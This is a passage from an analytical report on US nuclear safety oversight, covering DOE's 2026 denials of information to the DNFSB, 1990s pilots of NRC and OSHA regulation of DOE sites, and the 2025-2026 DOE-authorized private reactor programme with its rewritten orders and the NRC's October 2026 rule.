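The argument about drafts is much weaker, because DOE had made it in 2018 and Congress had then changed the law. An adviser who sees a rule only once it is in force is also less able to improve it. On nuclear weapons, McConnell and Sosson left out the sentence after the exclusion, which gives the board any weapons information "necessary to carry out the functions of the Board". The board oversees the buildings where people take warheads apart, though it does not judge warhead designs.

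### What DOE refused

The board's January 2026 report listed delays but no formal refusals. In its next report to Congress, on 10 July, the DNFSB (2026) listed eight explicit denials and called its access problems the most significant in its history.

Four of the denials concerned the Nevada National Security Site. NNSA cut off regular reports from its field office and a schedule of safety basis work, then restored them with parts blacked out. It also refused to let the board's staff attend meetings of the council that plans the plutonium experiments, or see the council's schedule. Elsewhere, NNSA excluded the staff from meetings about which buildings and safety systems to upgrade, and from a regular safety call with its sites, though it sent them the slides. It stopped sending a weekly report from the Y-12 plant in Tennessee because the report contained "deliberative or pre-decisional" information.

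The most serious of the eight denials was at Pantex. NNSA had approved permanent exemptions from DOE's main safety basis requirements for two parts of the plant. The board asked for the technical reviews behind the approvals, and NNSA replied that they were "intended strictly for internal purposes". The exemptions were finished decisions about safety rules already in force, so even a narrow reading of the board's role would cover the reviews.

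The board could not complete another safety review at Pantex, which covered the electrical testers that workers use on nuclear explosives. A fault in a tester could send stray current into a weapon. NNSA met the board's staff twice about the testers in January and February. On 11 March, the day after the date on the memorandum, NNSA paused its cooperation while it considered whether the board had jurisdiction over the subject. It had not given an answer by July.

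DOE was also rewriting many of its safety rules without showing the board the drafts. The board had asked for the proposed changes to 10 CFR 835 and for the Secretary's memo on dropping the ALARA principle, with deadlines in December 2025 and January 2026, but had received neither by July. DOE had also stopped using the system through which its own safety experts and the board had commented on draft orders.

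DOE still answered three of the board's reporting requirements in the first half of 2026, and the April letter mentions "recent productive engagements". But Wright missed that letter's 30 May deadline and had still not answered it by the time of the July report. He does not appear to have replied publicly since. In late November, *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reported that restrictions continued in Nevada.

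The board has few ways to respond. It can complain to Congress, which took about a year and a half to overturn Order 140.1. Going to court would be difficult because the Justice Department holds that the president should settle disputes between federal agencies.

### How much the advice achieved

When DOE cooperated, the board could get large projects moving. After weapons production wound down around 1990, DOE was left with plutonium and other radioactive materials in unstable forms, some in containers not meant for long-term storage. In 1994 the board recommended that DOE stabilize them faster. DOE accepted, and over the following years it treated and repackaged much of the material, but so slowly that the board issued another recommendation in 2000.

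The board's former chairman Peter Winokur told Congress in 2012 that this kind of oversight had produced "a positive safety performance record", according to testimony quoted by LASG, a New Mexico disarmament group. He was defending his own agency, which has also opposed proposals to put DOE's sites under the NRC. Less than two years later, a drum burst at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, which the board oversees. Nobody can say how many accidents the board's advice prevented, because there was no similar weapons complex without a board to compare with.

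The acceptance of all seven worker safety recommendations is better evidence that DOE took the board seriously. An adviser can get a high acceptance rate by recommending only what the department is willing to do. But the board pressed DOE on the tritium facilities after DOE rejected its recommendation, and it kept publishing unwelcome findings after it lost its quorum. In October 2025 it reported that parts of the safety case for the Los Alamos plutonium facility rested on assumptions that nobody could verify, and that DOE was putting new production capability ahead of safety improvements to the building.

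The arrangement was weak because DOE faced no penalty for refusing information. A company that withholds a safety analysis from the NRC risks being denied a licence. NNSA would not discuss fire protection at PULSE but still got its exemption, because NNSA itself granted the exemption.

In 2026, the board's remaining oversight depends heavily on where it has people. At Los Alamos, the board warned about a June glovebox fire at the plutonium facility. Horwath (2026), in *Federal safety board raises concerns about glove box fire at Los Alamos*, reported that it was the fourth preventable glovebox fire there since 2023, and that most of the facility's gloveboxes lacked the required automatic fire suppression. The board's engineers also still publish reports on sites without resident inspectors. ExchangeMonitor's *WIPP experienced two ‘near misses’ in August, DNFSB says* (2026) drew on a September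 staff report about the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant.

Oversight is more vulnerable in Nevada, where the board has no resident inspectors and its staff relied on the reports, databases and online meetings that NNSA has now restricted. NNSA is meanwhile planning a wider range of hazardous nuclear work at the site.

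## Attempts to put Energy Department sites under outside regulators

In the 1990s DOE proposed to end its self-regulation. Hazel O'Leary, President Clinton's first Energy Secretary, announced in 1993 that the department would seek outside regulation of worker safety, and in 1996 she proposed the same for nuclear safety. Her successor, Federico Peña, decided to test the idea first, and the next secretary, Bill Richardson, dropped it in 1999.

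### From a promise to a trial

In February 1994 four House members proposed the first bill on nuclear safety, which would have had the NRC license all new DOE weapons and research facilities and a commission consider what to do about the existing ones. John Ahearne, a former NRC chairman, told a hearing that the NRC should regulate the weapons sites. The chairman of the DNFSB opposed this, and DOE asked for time to study the bill. The bill never got out of committee, according to the DNFSB's *Role of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (1998), a report that Congress had requested.

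In January 1995 O'Leary set up the advisory committee, co-chaired by Ahearne, that later declared self-regulation a failure. That December the committee recommended outside regulation of nearly every aspect of safety. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces safety rules in private workplaces, would protect most workers, and the Environmental Protection Agency would keep its existing role. The members could not agree on whether the NRC or a restructured DNFSB should regulate nuclear safety.

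A working group of federal officials, most of them from DOE, favoured the NRC as the regulator. Under their ten-year plan of December 1996, the NRC would first regulate research and nuclear energy facilities, then the cleanup sites, and finally the weapons sites, when it would also absorb the DNFSB. O'Leary endorsed the plan and said she would ask Congress for a law, but she left office the following month.

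Peña and the NRC's chairman, Shirley Jackson, agreed in June 1997 to run a trial before asking for legislation. The two agencies signed a memorandum on 21 November 1997 for pilots at six to ten sites over two years. As late as August 1998, the DOE wrote to the DNFSB that there would be "clear benefits from external regulation" (DOE, 1998). Six months later, after three pilots, Richardson cancelled the rest.

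### How the NRC simulated regulation

In a simulation, NRC staff compared a facility's equipment, procedures and practices with the standards they thought it should meet, but they could not require any changes. According to *Status Report of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission Task Force* (Callan, 1997), the first three sites had to be outside the weapons programme, resemble places the NRC already licensed, be new or have a long working life ahead, and be willing to take part. Rezendes reported that managers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California volunteered because they were confident of a good result.

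Berkeley was the first pilot site, in late 1997. The laboratory had developed around particle accelerators and had promised never to hold enough fissile material for a nuclear chain reaction. NRC staff inspected it, and the pilot produced a mock licence application and a mock licence. The staff found no significant safety problems and thought that a single broad licence, like those that large universities hold, would cover the whole laboratory. They estimated that regulating it would take a fifth of one employee's time each year. The harder problems were legal, such as the NRC's lack of authority over accelerators.

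The Radiochemical Engineering Development Center at Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, was more hazardous. It makes targets for a nearby research reactor and later separates californium and other very heavy elements from them, using remote handling in shielded rooms called hot cells. The NRC judged the center safe but found a gap in its regulations. Some of the heavy elements can sustain a chain reaction, but the NRC classed them as by-products and had no rules for preventing a chain reaction in them, because none of its licensees held enough for this to be a concern. The NRC staff applied the rules for plutonium and enriched uranium instead.

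The last pilot was at the Receiving Basin for Offsite Fuel at the Savannah River Site, a storage pool for used fuel, mostly from research reactors. NRC staff saw no need to change how workers handled the fuel, but the basin would not have met the NRC's rules for tracking nuclear material. It was an odd choice, because DOE planned to empty it around 2006 and the working group had wanted to leave out facilities due to close within ten years. DOE offered it after having second thoughts about a fuel store in Idaho. Jackson, who had visited the basin, said in the NRC's *Briefing on Status of External Regulation of DOE Facilities* (1999) that she didn't know why it was in the pilot.

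Dicus (1999), in *External Regulation of DOE Facilities*, told Congress that the NRC had concluded the three facilities would need few changes and had found no significant obstacle to regulating similar ones. She recommended regulating whole sites rather than single buildings, because the buildings shared services such as radiation protection and emergency planning.

OSHA's inspectors found more to correct. At Oak Ridge they counted 75 violations, 54 of them "serious" and two in need of immediate action, and calculated a simulated fine of $75,000. The simulated fine at Berkeley was $58,000. OSHA officials said they would expect similar results at private sites of that size, so DOE was not unusually careless. But DOE's own oversight had left these hazards in place, and real fines would have given the contractors a reason to fix them sooner.

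### The dispute over the results

Richardson announced the retreat in a letter to Congress on 19 February 1999. He wrote that many of the expected benefits had not appeared, and that costs and other difficulties seemed to outweigh the benefits. Jones (1999) compared the agencies' positions for GAO in *Uncertain Future for External Regulation of Worker and Nuclear Facility Safety* and disagreed with Richardson.

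| | DOE | NRC | GAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time cost at the three sites | $7 million to $23 million, possibly much more | About $2 million | DOE's estimates "appear inflated" |
| Yearly cost at the three sites | $2 million to $4 million | Under $1 million | DOE could offset some of it by cutting its own oversight |
| Benefits | Many not demonstrated | No conflict of interest, more public scrutiny, more stable rules | Better safety, accountability and credibility |
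| Next step | No legislation | Willing to regulate if Congress provided the money and staff | Congress had enough information to decide |

The largest disputed cost was $75 million for dismantling two disused accelerators at Berkeley. DOE feared that the NRC would make it do the work sooner. Jones found that the laboratory had always planned to dismantle them. Jones also found that the figure came from a 1992 report and that the laboratory had since given DOE an estimate about half as high. The NRC had told DOE that it would probably allow a delay. DOE also counted about $4 million for radiation alarms at Oak Ridge that the NRC would probably not have required.

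The estimates also differed because DOE assumed that it would keep all its existing safety oversight and add the NRC on top, while the NRC assumed that DOE would step back and supervise its contractors much as a company's head office does. At Berkeley, the radiation safety officer was taking direction from three parts of DOE. NRC commissioner Edward McGaffigan admitted that there would be little benefit if DOE kept "micromanaging the laboratory" and the NRC became an extra layer. The pilots couldn't settle this, because DOE did not give up any oversight during them.

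The agencies had agreed to write a joint report. NRC staff said they could have accepted the May 1998 version, but that DOE later cut most of a section on the benefits of outside regulation. The NRC eventually sent Congress its own report, which it announced in a July press release (NRC 1999).

GAO's criticism of the cost figures was convincing, but GAO overstated the evidence when it said the pilots showed that outside regulation improves safety. The NRC had found nothing significant to improve in nuclear safety. Its staff instead cited public confidence and a clearly defined process as benefits.

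A real licence soon provided better evidence than the simulations. On 19 March 1999 the NRC licensed DOE to store debris from Three Mile Island's melted reactor core in Idaho. It accepted DOE's existing environmental study, let DOE insure itself, and required 90 days' notice before a change of contractor. DOE had cited similar issues as obstacles during the pilots. By then the NRC was licensing, certifying or reviewing more than 20 of DOE's projects.

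### What a trial without weapons sites could show

The pilots gave good evidence that the NRC could regulate a modern, well-run research laboratory without requiring it to be rebuilt. They also revealed practical problems that a paper study might have missed, such as the lack of rules for heavy elements.

The pilots provided little evidence about the rest of the complex. About 80 percent of DOE's nuclear facilities belonged to its defence and cleanup programmes, and the pilots included no weapons plant, heavily contaminated building or reactor. The pilot facilities at Oak Ridge and Savannah River had recently updated their safety analyses. Carl Paperiello, the NRC official who presented the results, acknowledged that the good findings might partly reflect how the agencies had chosen the sites. He wanted to try a whole site next, preferably Oak Ridge. Greta Dicus, then an NRC commissioner,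 warned that many other DOE facilities were probably less safe and that bringing them under the NRC would be "very costly".

The cost of regulating Berkeley therefore can't be scaled up to estimate the cost for all of DOE. In 1995 the NRC estimated that regulating the whole department would take 1,100 to 1,600 more staff and $150 million to $200 million a year, at least ten times what the DNFSB was spending on its advisory work.

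A simulation also could not show what would happen when the regulator said no. It left open whether DOE would delay a warhead programme to satisfy the NRC, how the two agencies would handle classified evidence, and whether a president would overrule the regulator. Those questions matter most for a secret project that the government considers urgent.

Leaving the weapons sites until last was sensible, since the NRC would have gained years of experience before it reached them. Richardson's decision stopped the process at its easiest stage, so Congress could no longer learn from the harder sites, and opponents could still argue, correctly, that nobody had tested outside regulation there.

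### The case against licensing weapons work

The DNFSB made the most detailed case against NRC regulation of the weapons sites. O'Leary's plan would have abolished the board, which gave it a reason to object, but its arguments deserve an answer.

The DNFSB's main worry was delay, because NRC licensing gave opponents of a project a right to hearings and then to court appeals. It cited a private uranium enrichment plant in Louisiana whose licence application had failed after several years of hearings. It argued that opponents of nuclear weapons could use the same process to block a weapons facility, and so overturn a decision by the president and Congress. Delay could also stop safety improvements to old buildings.

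The board also thought the usual penalties made no sense for a weapons programme, because refusing a licence would halt work the country needed and fining DOE would only take money away from safety.

The point about fines is weaker than it looks, because the NRC had proposed licensing the University of California, rather than DOE, at Berkeley, and a fine on a contractor would not necessarily come out of DOE's safety budget. The board was right about the power to refuse a licence, but Congress had options between full commercial licensing and no regulator. It could have let the president override a refusal in writing, much as he can exempt a site from the hazardous waste law, and it could have limited the hearings.

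The board cited a DOE estimate that putting all the department's nuclear facilities under the NRC would cost $3.9 billion to $7.4 billion over more than a decade. DOE reached the lower figure by assuming that one licence could cover several facilities and that contractors would become 40 percent more productive, and the higher figure by assuming a separate licence for each major facility and no savings. The wide range supports the board's claim that savings were unproven, but it doesn't prove that regulation would cost more than it was worth.

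The board also argued that its advice was working. By November 1998 it had issued 38 sets of recommendations, and no secretary had rejected any of them. The argument was fair at the time, but it depended on DOE's continued cooperation, which broke down in 2026.

Joseph DiNunno, who had sat on both the DNFSB and O'Leary's advisory committee, repeated much of this case after leaving the board. In *Regulation of DOE Nuclear Facilities* (2002), he argued that DOE had already fixed its worst problems and that changing regulators would distract it from further improvement. The head of the cleanup contractor at Rocky Flats had warned that moving to the NRC could delay the plant's closure by up to three years. DiNunno also quoted Senator Bennett Johnston, who accepted in 1996 that an outside regulator might have prevented much of the Cold War contamination. Johnston thought the need for one might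 have passed because DOE had closed its production plants and abandoned its big reactor projects, but he added that the need might return.

DiNunno also pointed to DOE's low injury rates, but his figures show that its ten science laboratories averaged 1.6 injuries or illnesses serious enough to cause lost work time per 100 full-time workers a year from 1995 to 2001. The rate at private research and testing laboratories in 2000 was 0.5. This gap weakens his claim that the injury figures gave no reason for change, though it doesn't prove that OSHA would have made DOE's laboratories safer, because they may have done more hazardous work, such as construction.

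### The second attempt at the science laboratories

Supporters in Congress kept trying after 1999. In March 2000, at a hearing on another bill, the NRC (2000) repeated that it could be DOE's sole outside regulator for nuclear safety. In late 2001 a House and Senate conference committee told DOE to plan for the NRC and OSHA to take over as regulators of its ten science laboratories from the 2004 fiscal year. The ten included Berkeley, Argonne and Oak Ridge but none of the weapons laboratories, so the DNFSB's strongest objection did not apply.

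DOE called its position "neutral". In July 2002 it sent Congress a plan to study the costs and benefits at two laboratories, and then at the other eight if the results were favourable. In the same document, DOE said that within two years all ten could move to OSHA regulation and eight could move to NRC regulation. Jones (2002), in *Observations on Externally Regulating Nuclear and Worker Safety in DOE's Science Laboratories*, told Congress that the question was no longer whether DOE should make the change but how.

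The contractors supported outside regulation if DOE reduced its own oversight. They told GAO that they could then cut their environment, safety and health staff by up to 30 percent. Battelle, which ran or helped to run three of the laboratories, said this work took up a third to a half less of the budget at private laboratories with outside regulators. At NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, where outside agencies regulated safety, one of the 23 people in the government's site office worked on environment, safety and health, compared with five of 15 at DOE's Berkeley laboratory.

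These figures counter the DNFSB's 1996 claim that no organisation saves money when it gains another regulator. An organisation can save money if the new regulator replaces existing oversight. But the contractors had a financial reason to want fewer inspectors, and DiNunno reasonably complained that nobody had explained how the laboratories would improve safety with fewer people.

Congress never passed the law that the transfer required, and DOE still regulates nuclear safety at these laboratories.

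### The uranium enrichment plants

Two very large DOE plants did come under outside regulators. Paducah in Kentucky and Portsmouth in Ohio enriched uranium, first for weapons and later mainly for power reactors. In the Energy Policy Act of 1992, Congress created a government corporation, the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), to lease and run the plants as a business. The act put worker safety at the plants under OSHA and nuclear safety under the NRC, which took over in March 1997. The government sold USEC to private investors in 1998.

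Both plants dated from the 1950s and would have struggled to meet the rules for new ones. Congress did not require them to have normal licences, and the NRC instead issued certificates of compliance, which USEC had to renew periodically. DOE drew up a plan with deadlines for fixing whatever fell short. The NRC took public comments but did not have to hold the trial-like hearings that worried the DNFSB. It could also extend deadlines, and in July 1999 it gave the plants another year to finish their earthquake protection.

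The change brought in new inspectors, and a "wall-to-wall" inspection found more than 22,000 violations of OSHA's standards at the two sites, according to a 1997 study by the National Academy of Public Administration that DiNunno quotes. Most posed no serious danger, and DOE paid to correct those that did. USEC and its workers agreed that many of the technical violations were not worth fixing. The academy concluded that the transfer had forced safety improvements at Paducah, but that the agencies' overlapping responsibilities sometimes left the contractor unsure whose rules applied.

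DOE attributed as much as 16 percent of the plants' annual operating costs to regulation, and the DNFSB inferred that regulating the most hazardous weapons facilities would cost tens of millions of dollars per plant each year. But the 16 percent was the total cost of regulation, not the increase caused by changing regulators, since DOE's own safety rules had also cost money.

This experience is more useful than the pilots because the regulators had real powers over old, complicated plants that stayed open. But the plants' purpose changed around the time of the transfer. By the 1990s they supplied fuel to utilities, so a delay threatened USEC's revenue rather than the nuclear stockpile. USEC stopped enriching uranium at Portsmouth in 2001 and at Paducah in 2013, and the plants later returned to DOE for cleanup.

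### The mixed-oxide fuel plant

Congress also put one large new project under the NRC from the start. After the Cold War, DOE wanted a plant to turn surplus weapons plutonium into mixed-oxide (plutonium-uranium) fuel for commercial reactors. It planned to ask Congress by April 1998 to let the NRC license the plant, but then decided to keep regulating the project itself while it studied the question. In October 1998, Congress gave the NRC authority to license the plant.

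DOE's contractor applied in 2001 for permission to build the plant at the Savannah River Site. The NRC granted it in March 2005, after DOE had changed its plans for the plutonium and the contractor had revised the application. Opponents won a hearing but did not stop the plant. The review took about four years, which supports the DNFSB's warning about delay, although DOE's own changes caused part of that delay.

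Construction began in 2007, when DOE expected the plant to cost $4.8 billion. By 2016 the estimate had reached about $17 billion, and in October 2018 DOE cancelled the unfinished project. The NRC's rules probably added to the cost, but DOE had approved the 2007 budget before the design was complete, and its own nuclear projects must also meet demanding quality standards.

Hanford's waste treatment plant offers a rough comparison. DOE considered NRC licensing there too, and NRC staff spent years preparing, but DiNunno says the department dropped the idea for fear of delay. Even without NRC licensing, the cost estimate rose from $4.3 billion in 2000 to $16.8 billion in 2016, and the plant did not treat its first radioactive waste until October 2025.

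## Private reactors approved by the Energy Department, 2025-2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered a pilot programme for private reactors that would need DOE's authorization but no NRC licence. Reformers in the 1990s had wanted the opposite change, moving DOE's own facilities to the NRC. Executive Order 14301, published in the Federal Register as *Reforming Nuclear Reactor Testing at the Department of Energy* (2025), told the Secretary of Energy to set up the programme outside the national laboratories and approve at least three reactors in it. The goal was for all three to reach criticality, the point at which a reactor sustains a chain reaction, by 4 July 2026, the country's 250th birthday.

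### The contract exemption

The order relies on the 1954 exemption for contractors who work "under contract with and for the account of" the government's nuclear agency. Until 2025, DOE had mostly used this exemption for a few reactors on government land. POWER Magazine called the pilot programme a significant departure from decades of licensing precedent.

The new reactors don't fit the old wording well. The companies own the designs, raise the money and hope to sell the results. Michael Goff, a senior DOE official, told them at a meeting in June 2025 that the programme was "not a funding opportunity". It isn't obvious what DOE gets for its own account, apart from test results.

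The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 was a second obstacle, because it lets the NRC license new government demonstration reactors that are used to show a design is commercially suitable. Trump's order deals with this by finding that the pilot reactors are for research. It says they will test "fundamental technological viability" and will not produce commercial electricity.

That fairly describes a tiny first core whose builder wants to check the physics, but it is harder to reconcile with what DOE and the companies say about the programme. DOE says on its website that the new pathway is meant "to fast-track commercial licensing". Deep Fission, which wants to lower reactors down mile-deep boreholes, said its project was "not designed as a one-time criticality test", according to World Nuclear News' *US test reactors achieve milestones* (2026). The company intends the same reactor to become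 an NRC-licensed commercial unit.

In August 2025, three House Democrats asked Energy Secretary Chris Wright whether the pilot reactors were demonstration reactors. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Breaking News Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives* (2026) calls the framework "legally dubious". The president's finding does not settle what the 1974 Act means, and a court could read the Act differently.

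The law firm Orrick explains in *Proposed NRC Rule Leverages DOE and DOW Authorizations for More Efficient Licensing* (2026) that DOE cannot authorize a reactor that runs as part of an electric utility's system. A company that wants to sell power to the public still has to go to the NRC eventually.

An AI law that exempted work done under a government contract could have the same weakness. A private developer might escape the law by signing a contract with a friendly department, even if the developer paid for the training.

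### Eleven projects and their support teams

On 12 August 2025 DOE selected 11 projects from ten companies. Its approval process broadly resembles NRC licensing. A company first signs a safety design agreement, which settles what rules apply and how it will analyse the reactor's hazards. It then writes a preliminary safety analysis for construction and a final one for operation. DOE can also set "hold points" after start-up, where the company must wait for permission to go further.

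About 30 DOE experts reviewed the designs with help from around a dozen on loan from the NRC, according to *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (Brumfiel, 2026), a report for the American public radio network NPR. The NRC staff brought experience that DOE needed, but some of them could later review a licence application for a design they had helped DOE approve.

Trump's order also gave each applicant a team to help it get through the process quickly, even though the team had to include people from any part of DOE with the power to "deconflict, oppose, or approve the application". Each member reported directly to the Secretary. DOE called the group the "Concierge Team" in an internal memo that NPR obtained.

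This is an unusually clear conflict between promoting reactors and regulating them. Under the order, officials assist applications they could oppose, and they report to a Secretary who has a presidential deadline to meet. Seth Cohen, a DOE lawyer responsible for carrying out the orders, told the companies, "Our job is to make sure that the government is no longer a barrier." No public evidence shows that a support team overruled a safety reviewer, but a reviewer with doubts would have known what the Secretary wanted and by what date.

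### The rewritten orders

Executive Order 14301 gave DOE 90 days to revise its rules so that it could approve reactors much faster. Staff based mainly at Idaho National Laboratory rewrote the department's orders, which DOE can change without public comment. Brumfiel obtained more than a dozen of the new orders and compared them with the old ones. DOE had cut over 750 pages, about two-thirds of the total.

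| Subject | Old orders | New orders |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Seven directives, over 500 pages | One order of 23 pages |
| Radioactive waste | A 59-page manual | A 25-page order with parts of the manual |
| Radioactive discharges into non-federal sewers | "Prohibited", with a few exceptions | "Should be avoided" |
| Protecting water supplies | "Best available technology" | No such requirement |
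| Critical safety systems | A designated engineer for each | No such requirement |

The new security order leaves out detailed requirements for firearms training, emergency drills and guards' working hours. Edwin Lyman, the nuclear power safety director at the Union of Concerned Scientists, said it let companies "write their own ticket". He was especially worried because some of the designs use more highly enriched uranium, which is more attractive to thieves.

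The page count alone is weak evidence, because DOE wrote the old orders for a department that also builds nuclear weapons, and a small test reactor does not need everything in them. The changes in wording are more serious. An inspector can tell a company to stop doing something the rules prohibit, but has little to enforce if the company merely "should" avoid it.

Vaguer rules may not save the companies much trouble. Christopher Hanson, who chaired the NRC from 2021 to 2025, told NPR that detailed rules had helped contractors know how to comply. Tison Campbell, a former NRC lawyer, pointed out that the Clean Water Act still limits what a company may put in a sewer, regardless of DOE's order. A company that reads only the order could break the law by accident.

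DOE at first shared the new orders only with the ten companies. It published them in February 2026, a month after Brumfiel's report, and told NPR it had done so in response to a Freedom of Information Act request. DOE said it had given the companies early copies as part of an "iterative effort". But the copies NPR had seen were marked "Approved", with no indication that they were drafts, according to NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026).

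Secrecy is the hardest part of the episode to defend. Kathryn Huff, who ran DOE's nuclear energy office from 2022 to 2024 and is open to changing some of the rules, asked why the public couldn't see what DOE had already shown the companies. Military secrecy didn't justify withholding a rule about sewers. Publishing the rules might also have let outside experts catch problems, like the one Campbell found, before the companies started building.

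### The ALARA change

The rewritten orders also dropped the principle that radiation doses should be kept "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). ALARA follows from the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that every dose adds some risk of cancer in proportion to its size. If the model is right, even a dose well under the limit adds a little risk and is worth avoiding when doing so costs little.

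In Executive Order 14300, his May 2025 order on the NRC, Trump called the model unscientific and told the NRC to reconsider both it and ALARA. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) noted that the order did not ask DOE to change anything. Facilities Dive reported that Wright ended ALARA at DOE in a memo dated 9 January 2026, arguing that it rested on a flawed view of risk and added unnecessary costs. The orders that Brumfiel saw suggest that DOE had started removing ALARA from the pilot programme's rules five months earlier, in August.

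After DOE's denial, a 21 January news report quoted by Campbell and colleagues still said that "ALARA remains the department's standard." The memo and the denial may both have been partly true. DOE's radiation regulation, 10 CFR 835, requires ALARA, and a memo from the Secretary cannot amend a regulation. But the new orders for the pilot reactors were already in use.

The case against ALARA is partly about cost. Without it, Campbell said, a company could pour less concrete for shielding and let employees work longer shifts. Huff thinks regulators have often applied the principle more strictly than the word "reasonably" allows. Emily Caffrey, a health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, agreed that ALARA had cost the industry money but did not think it had been "incredibly problematic".

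Scientists also find it very hard to measure the effects of small doses, because so many people get cancer for other reasons. The argument is therefore largely about who should bear the uncertainty. The legal limit for workers remains 5 rem a year, about 80 times the average measurable dose at DOE in 2025, so doses could rise a lot without exceeding it.

The NRC's own proposal, published on 1 July 2026, would replace ALARA with what the agency calls a graded approach and raise the dose limits for the radioactive material that plants release, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026).

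### Four reactors by 4 July

Four private reactors approved by DOE met the president's deadline of 4 July 2026 for reaching criticality. Antares Nuclear's Mark-0 reached it on 4 June, Valar Atomics' Ward 250 on 18 June, Deployable Energy's Unity on 1 July, and Aalo Atomics' test reactor at 12:20 a.m. on 4 July, according to World Nuclear News' *Criticality for fourth US microreactor to meet 4 July deadline* (2026).

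Trump's order had called for three pilot reactors outside the national laboratories. The Department of Energy (2026) used a looser test, counting any reactor it had authorized toward that goal. Only Valar's, in the Utah desert, was well away from a national laboratory. The other three ran at or beside Idaho National Laboratory. Deployable Energy was not among the companies the department had originally selected.

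Aalo still built its reactor in less than eight months, while Huff had said that a research reactor usually takes at least two years. Nick Touran, a nuclear engineer whose company is not in the programme, told Brumfiel (2026), in *Red, white and glowing blue*, "We haven't done anything this fast, basically ever." Touran thought it much better to build small reactors and see whether they had a market than to keep talking about them.

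Easier rules were probably only part of the reason. The companies had private money and the president's attention, and most of them chose a modest first test. DOE also exempted the reactors from environmental reviews. It is hard to tell how much time each of these saved, or whether DOE could have met the deadline with its old orders.

### What zero power means for safety

DOE described the tests of Antares' and Aalo's reactors as "zero-power". At zero power the chain reaction sustains itself, but at such a low level that the fuel barely warms up, so operators do not need a powerful cooling system. Very little radioactive waste builds up in the fuel, so even a serious accident would release little of it.

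A large commercial reactor produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat, and its fuel still gives off around 200 megawatts just after it shuts down. Leftover heat like this melted the core at Three Mile Island. Valar's reactor went beyond zero power and was producing tens of kilowatts by late June. Just after a shutdown, its fuel would give off only a few kilowatts, about as much as an electric kettle.

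The main danger at zero power is a sudden surge in the chain reaction. Such a surge can kill people nearby, as an uncontrolled chain reaction did at a uranium recovery plant in Rhode Island in 1964, but is unlikely to hurt anyone far away. DOE therefore had good reason to use lighter rules for these tests than the NRC uses for a power station.

The same facts limit what the four successes can prove. A company whose reactor goes critical has shown that it can build a core, load the fuel and control the reaction, but not that the reactor can get rid of its heat if a pump fails or coolant leaks. Lyman, who called the race "essentially an exercise in public relations", warned against confusing the tests with a reactor that can generate electricity safely.

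The next projects will be harder tests. Aalo plans a reactor at its Idaho site that would supply 10 megawatts of electricity to a data centre in 2027, which would require hundreds of times as much heat as Valar produced in June. DOE is also taking on more companies through the Nuclear Energy Launch Pad, which it announced in March 2026 to support a wider range of projects on federal and private land.

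Other reactors soon followed the first four. Oklo's Groves reactor, on private land in Texas, went critical in August. World Nuclear News' *US test reactor cleared for operations* (2026) reports that DOE lifted the reactor's last hold point in November. Westinghouse completed zero-power tests of its eVinci design in Nevada by late August, according to Patel's *Westinghouse eVinci Reaches Criticality Milestone at Nevada Test Site* (2026).

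No accident at any of these reactors seems to have become public by early December 2026. That is only mildly reassuring, because they have run for at most six months, mostly at very low power. DOE's new orders also require companies to keep fewer records and raise the dose a worker can receive before DOE must open an accident investigation. A minor mishap is therefore less likely to become public than it was under the old orders.

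### Pressure on the NRC

The pilot programme left the NRC's power to license commercial reactors unchanged, but another order Trump signed the same day changed how the agency was supposed to use it. The Federal Register's *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) directed the NRC to decide on any new reactor within 18 months, and to enforce the deadline by capping the fees it can charge applicants. It also called for staff cuts and for reducing to the legal minimum the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the outside experts who had warned about Fermi 1.

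The order also says that the NRC's mission "shall include facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety". Congress had moved partway in this direction with the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which says that the NRC should not unnecessarily limit nuclear energy. Any good regulator should avoid unnecessary limits, but facilitating the industry is a separate job, which the AEC had alongside regulation.

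The NRC had to rewrite most of its rules at the same time. Sabrina Atack, a senior NRC official, told reporters that the agency normally completes three to six rules a year and takes five to seven years on each. POWER Magazine reported that the agency had 33 under way at once and hoped to finish many of them in under two years. A February 2025 order covering most independent agencies now also requires White House review of the NRC's major rules.

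In June 2025 Trump dismissed Hanson, who had stayed on as a commissioner after giving up the chair. Hanson said the president had given no cause, although the 1974 Act requires one. Another commissioner, Annie Caputo, left abruptly soon afterwards.

The three House Democrats who wrote to Wright that August called Hanson's dismissal illegal. Nuclear News' *House E&C Democratic members question the DOE* (2025) summarises their other complaints. DOE had sent the NRC a staffer linked to the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team. The staffer had reportedly told NRC leaders to "rubber stamp" projects that DOE or the military had tested. The lawmakers also alleged that DOE staff had helped push out senior NRC officials, and noted that a DOE lawyer had become the NRC's chief counsel.

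These are claims by political opponents, and the "rubber stamp" remark comes from press reports about a private conversation. The written order is stronger evidence, because anyone at the NRC could read in it what the president expected, whatever the staffer said. It directs the NRC to create a fast route for designs that DOE or the military has tested, and to look only at new risks "rather than revisiting risks that have already been addressed" by those departments.

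### The October 2026 rule

The NRC carried out that instruction in a rule it finalised on 22 October 2026. It had proposed the rule in April and received 136 comments, according to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test Data* (2026). Reuters' *US nuclear power regulator allows applicants to include data from agency projects* (2026) reported that the NRC called the rule the first major change to reactor regulations since Trump ordered faster reviews.

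Normally, a company with a new kind of reactor must show through analysis, testing and experience that the design's safety features work. Under the NRC's final rule, the company can instead refer to an earlier authorization by DOE or the military. It must identify how that authorization satisfies the NRC's own requirements and address any differences between the two reactors, such as a new site, a changed design or other hazards.

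The rule is more cautious than the order behind it. The order directed the NRC not to revisit risks that another department had addressed, but the rule keeps the burden of proof on the applicant, and the NRC says in the rule that it will evaluate safety independently. Orrick's lawyers said the April draft, which had the same main conditions, was no "blank check". The Union of Concerned Scientists, however, says the NRC has agreed with DOE to greatly restrict its reviews of reactors that DOE has authorized.

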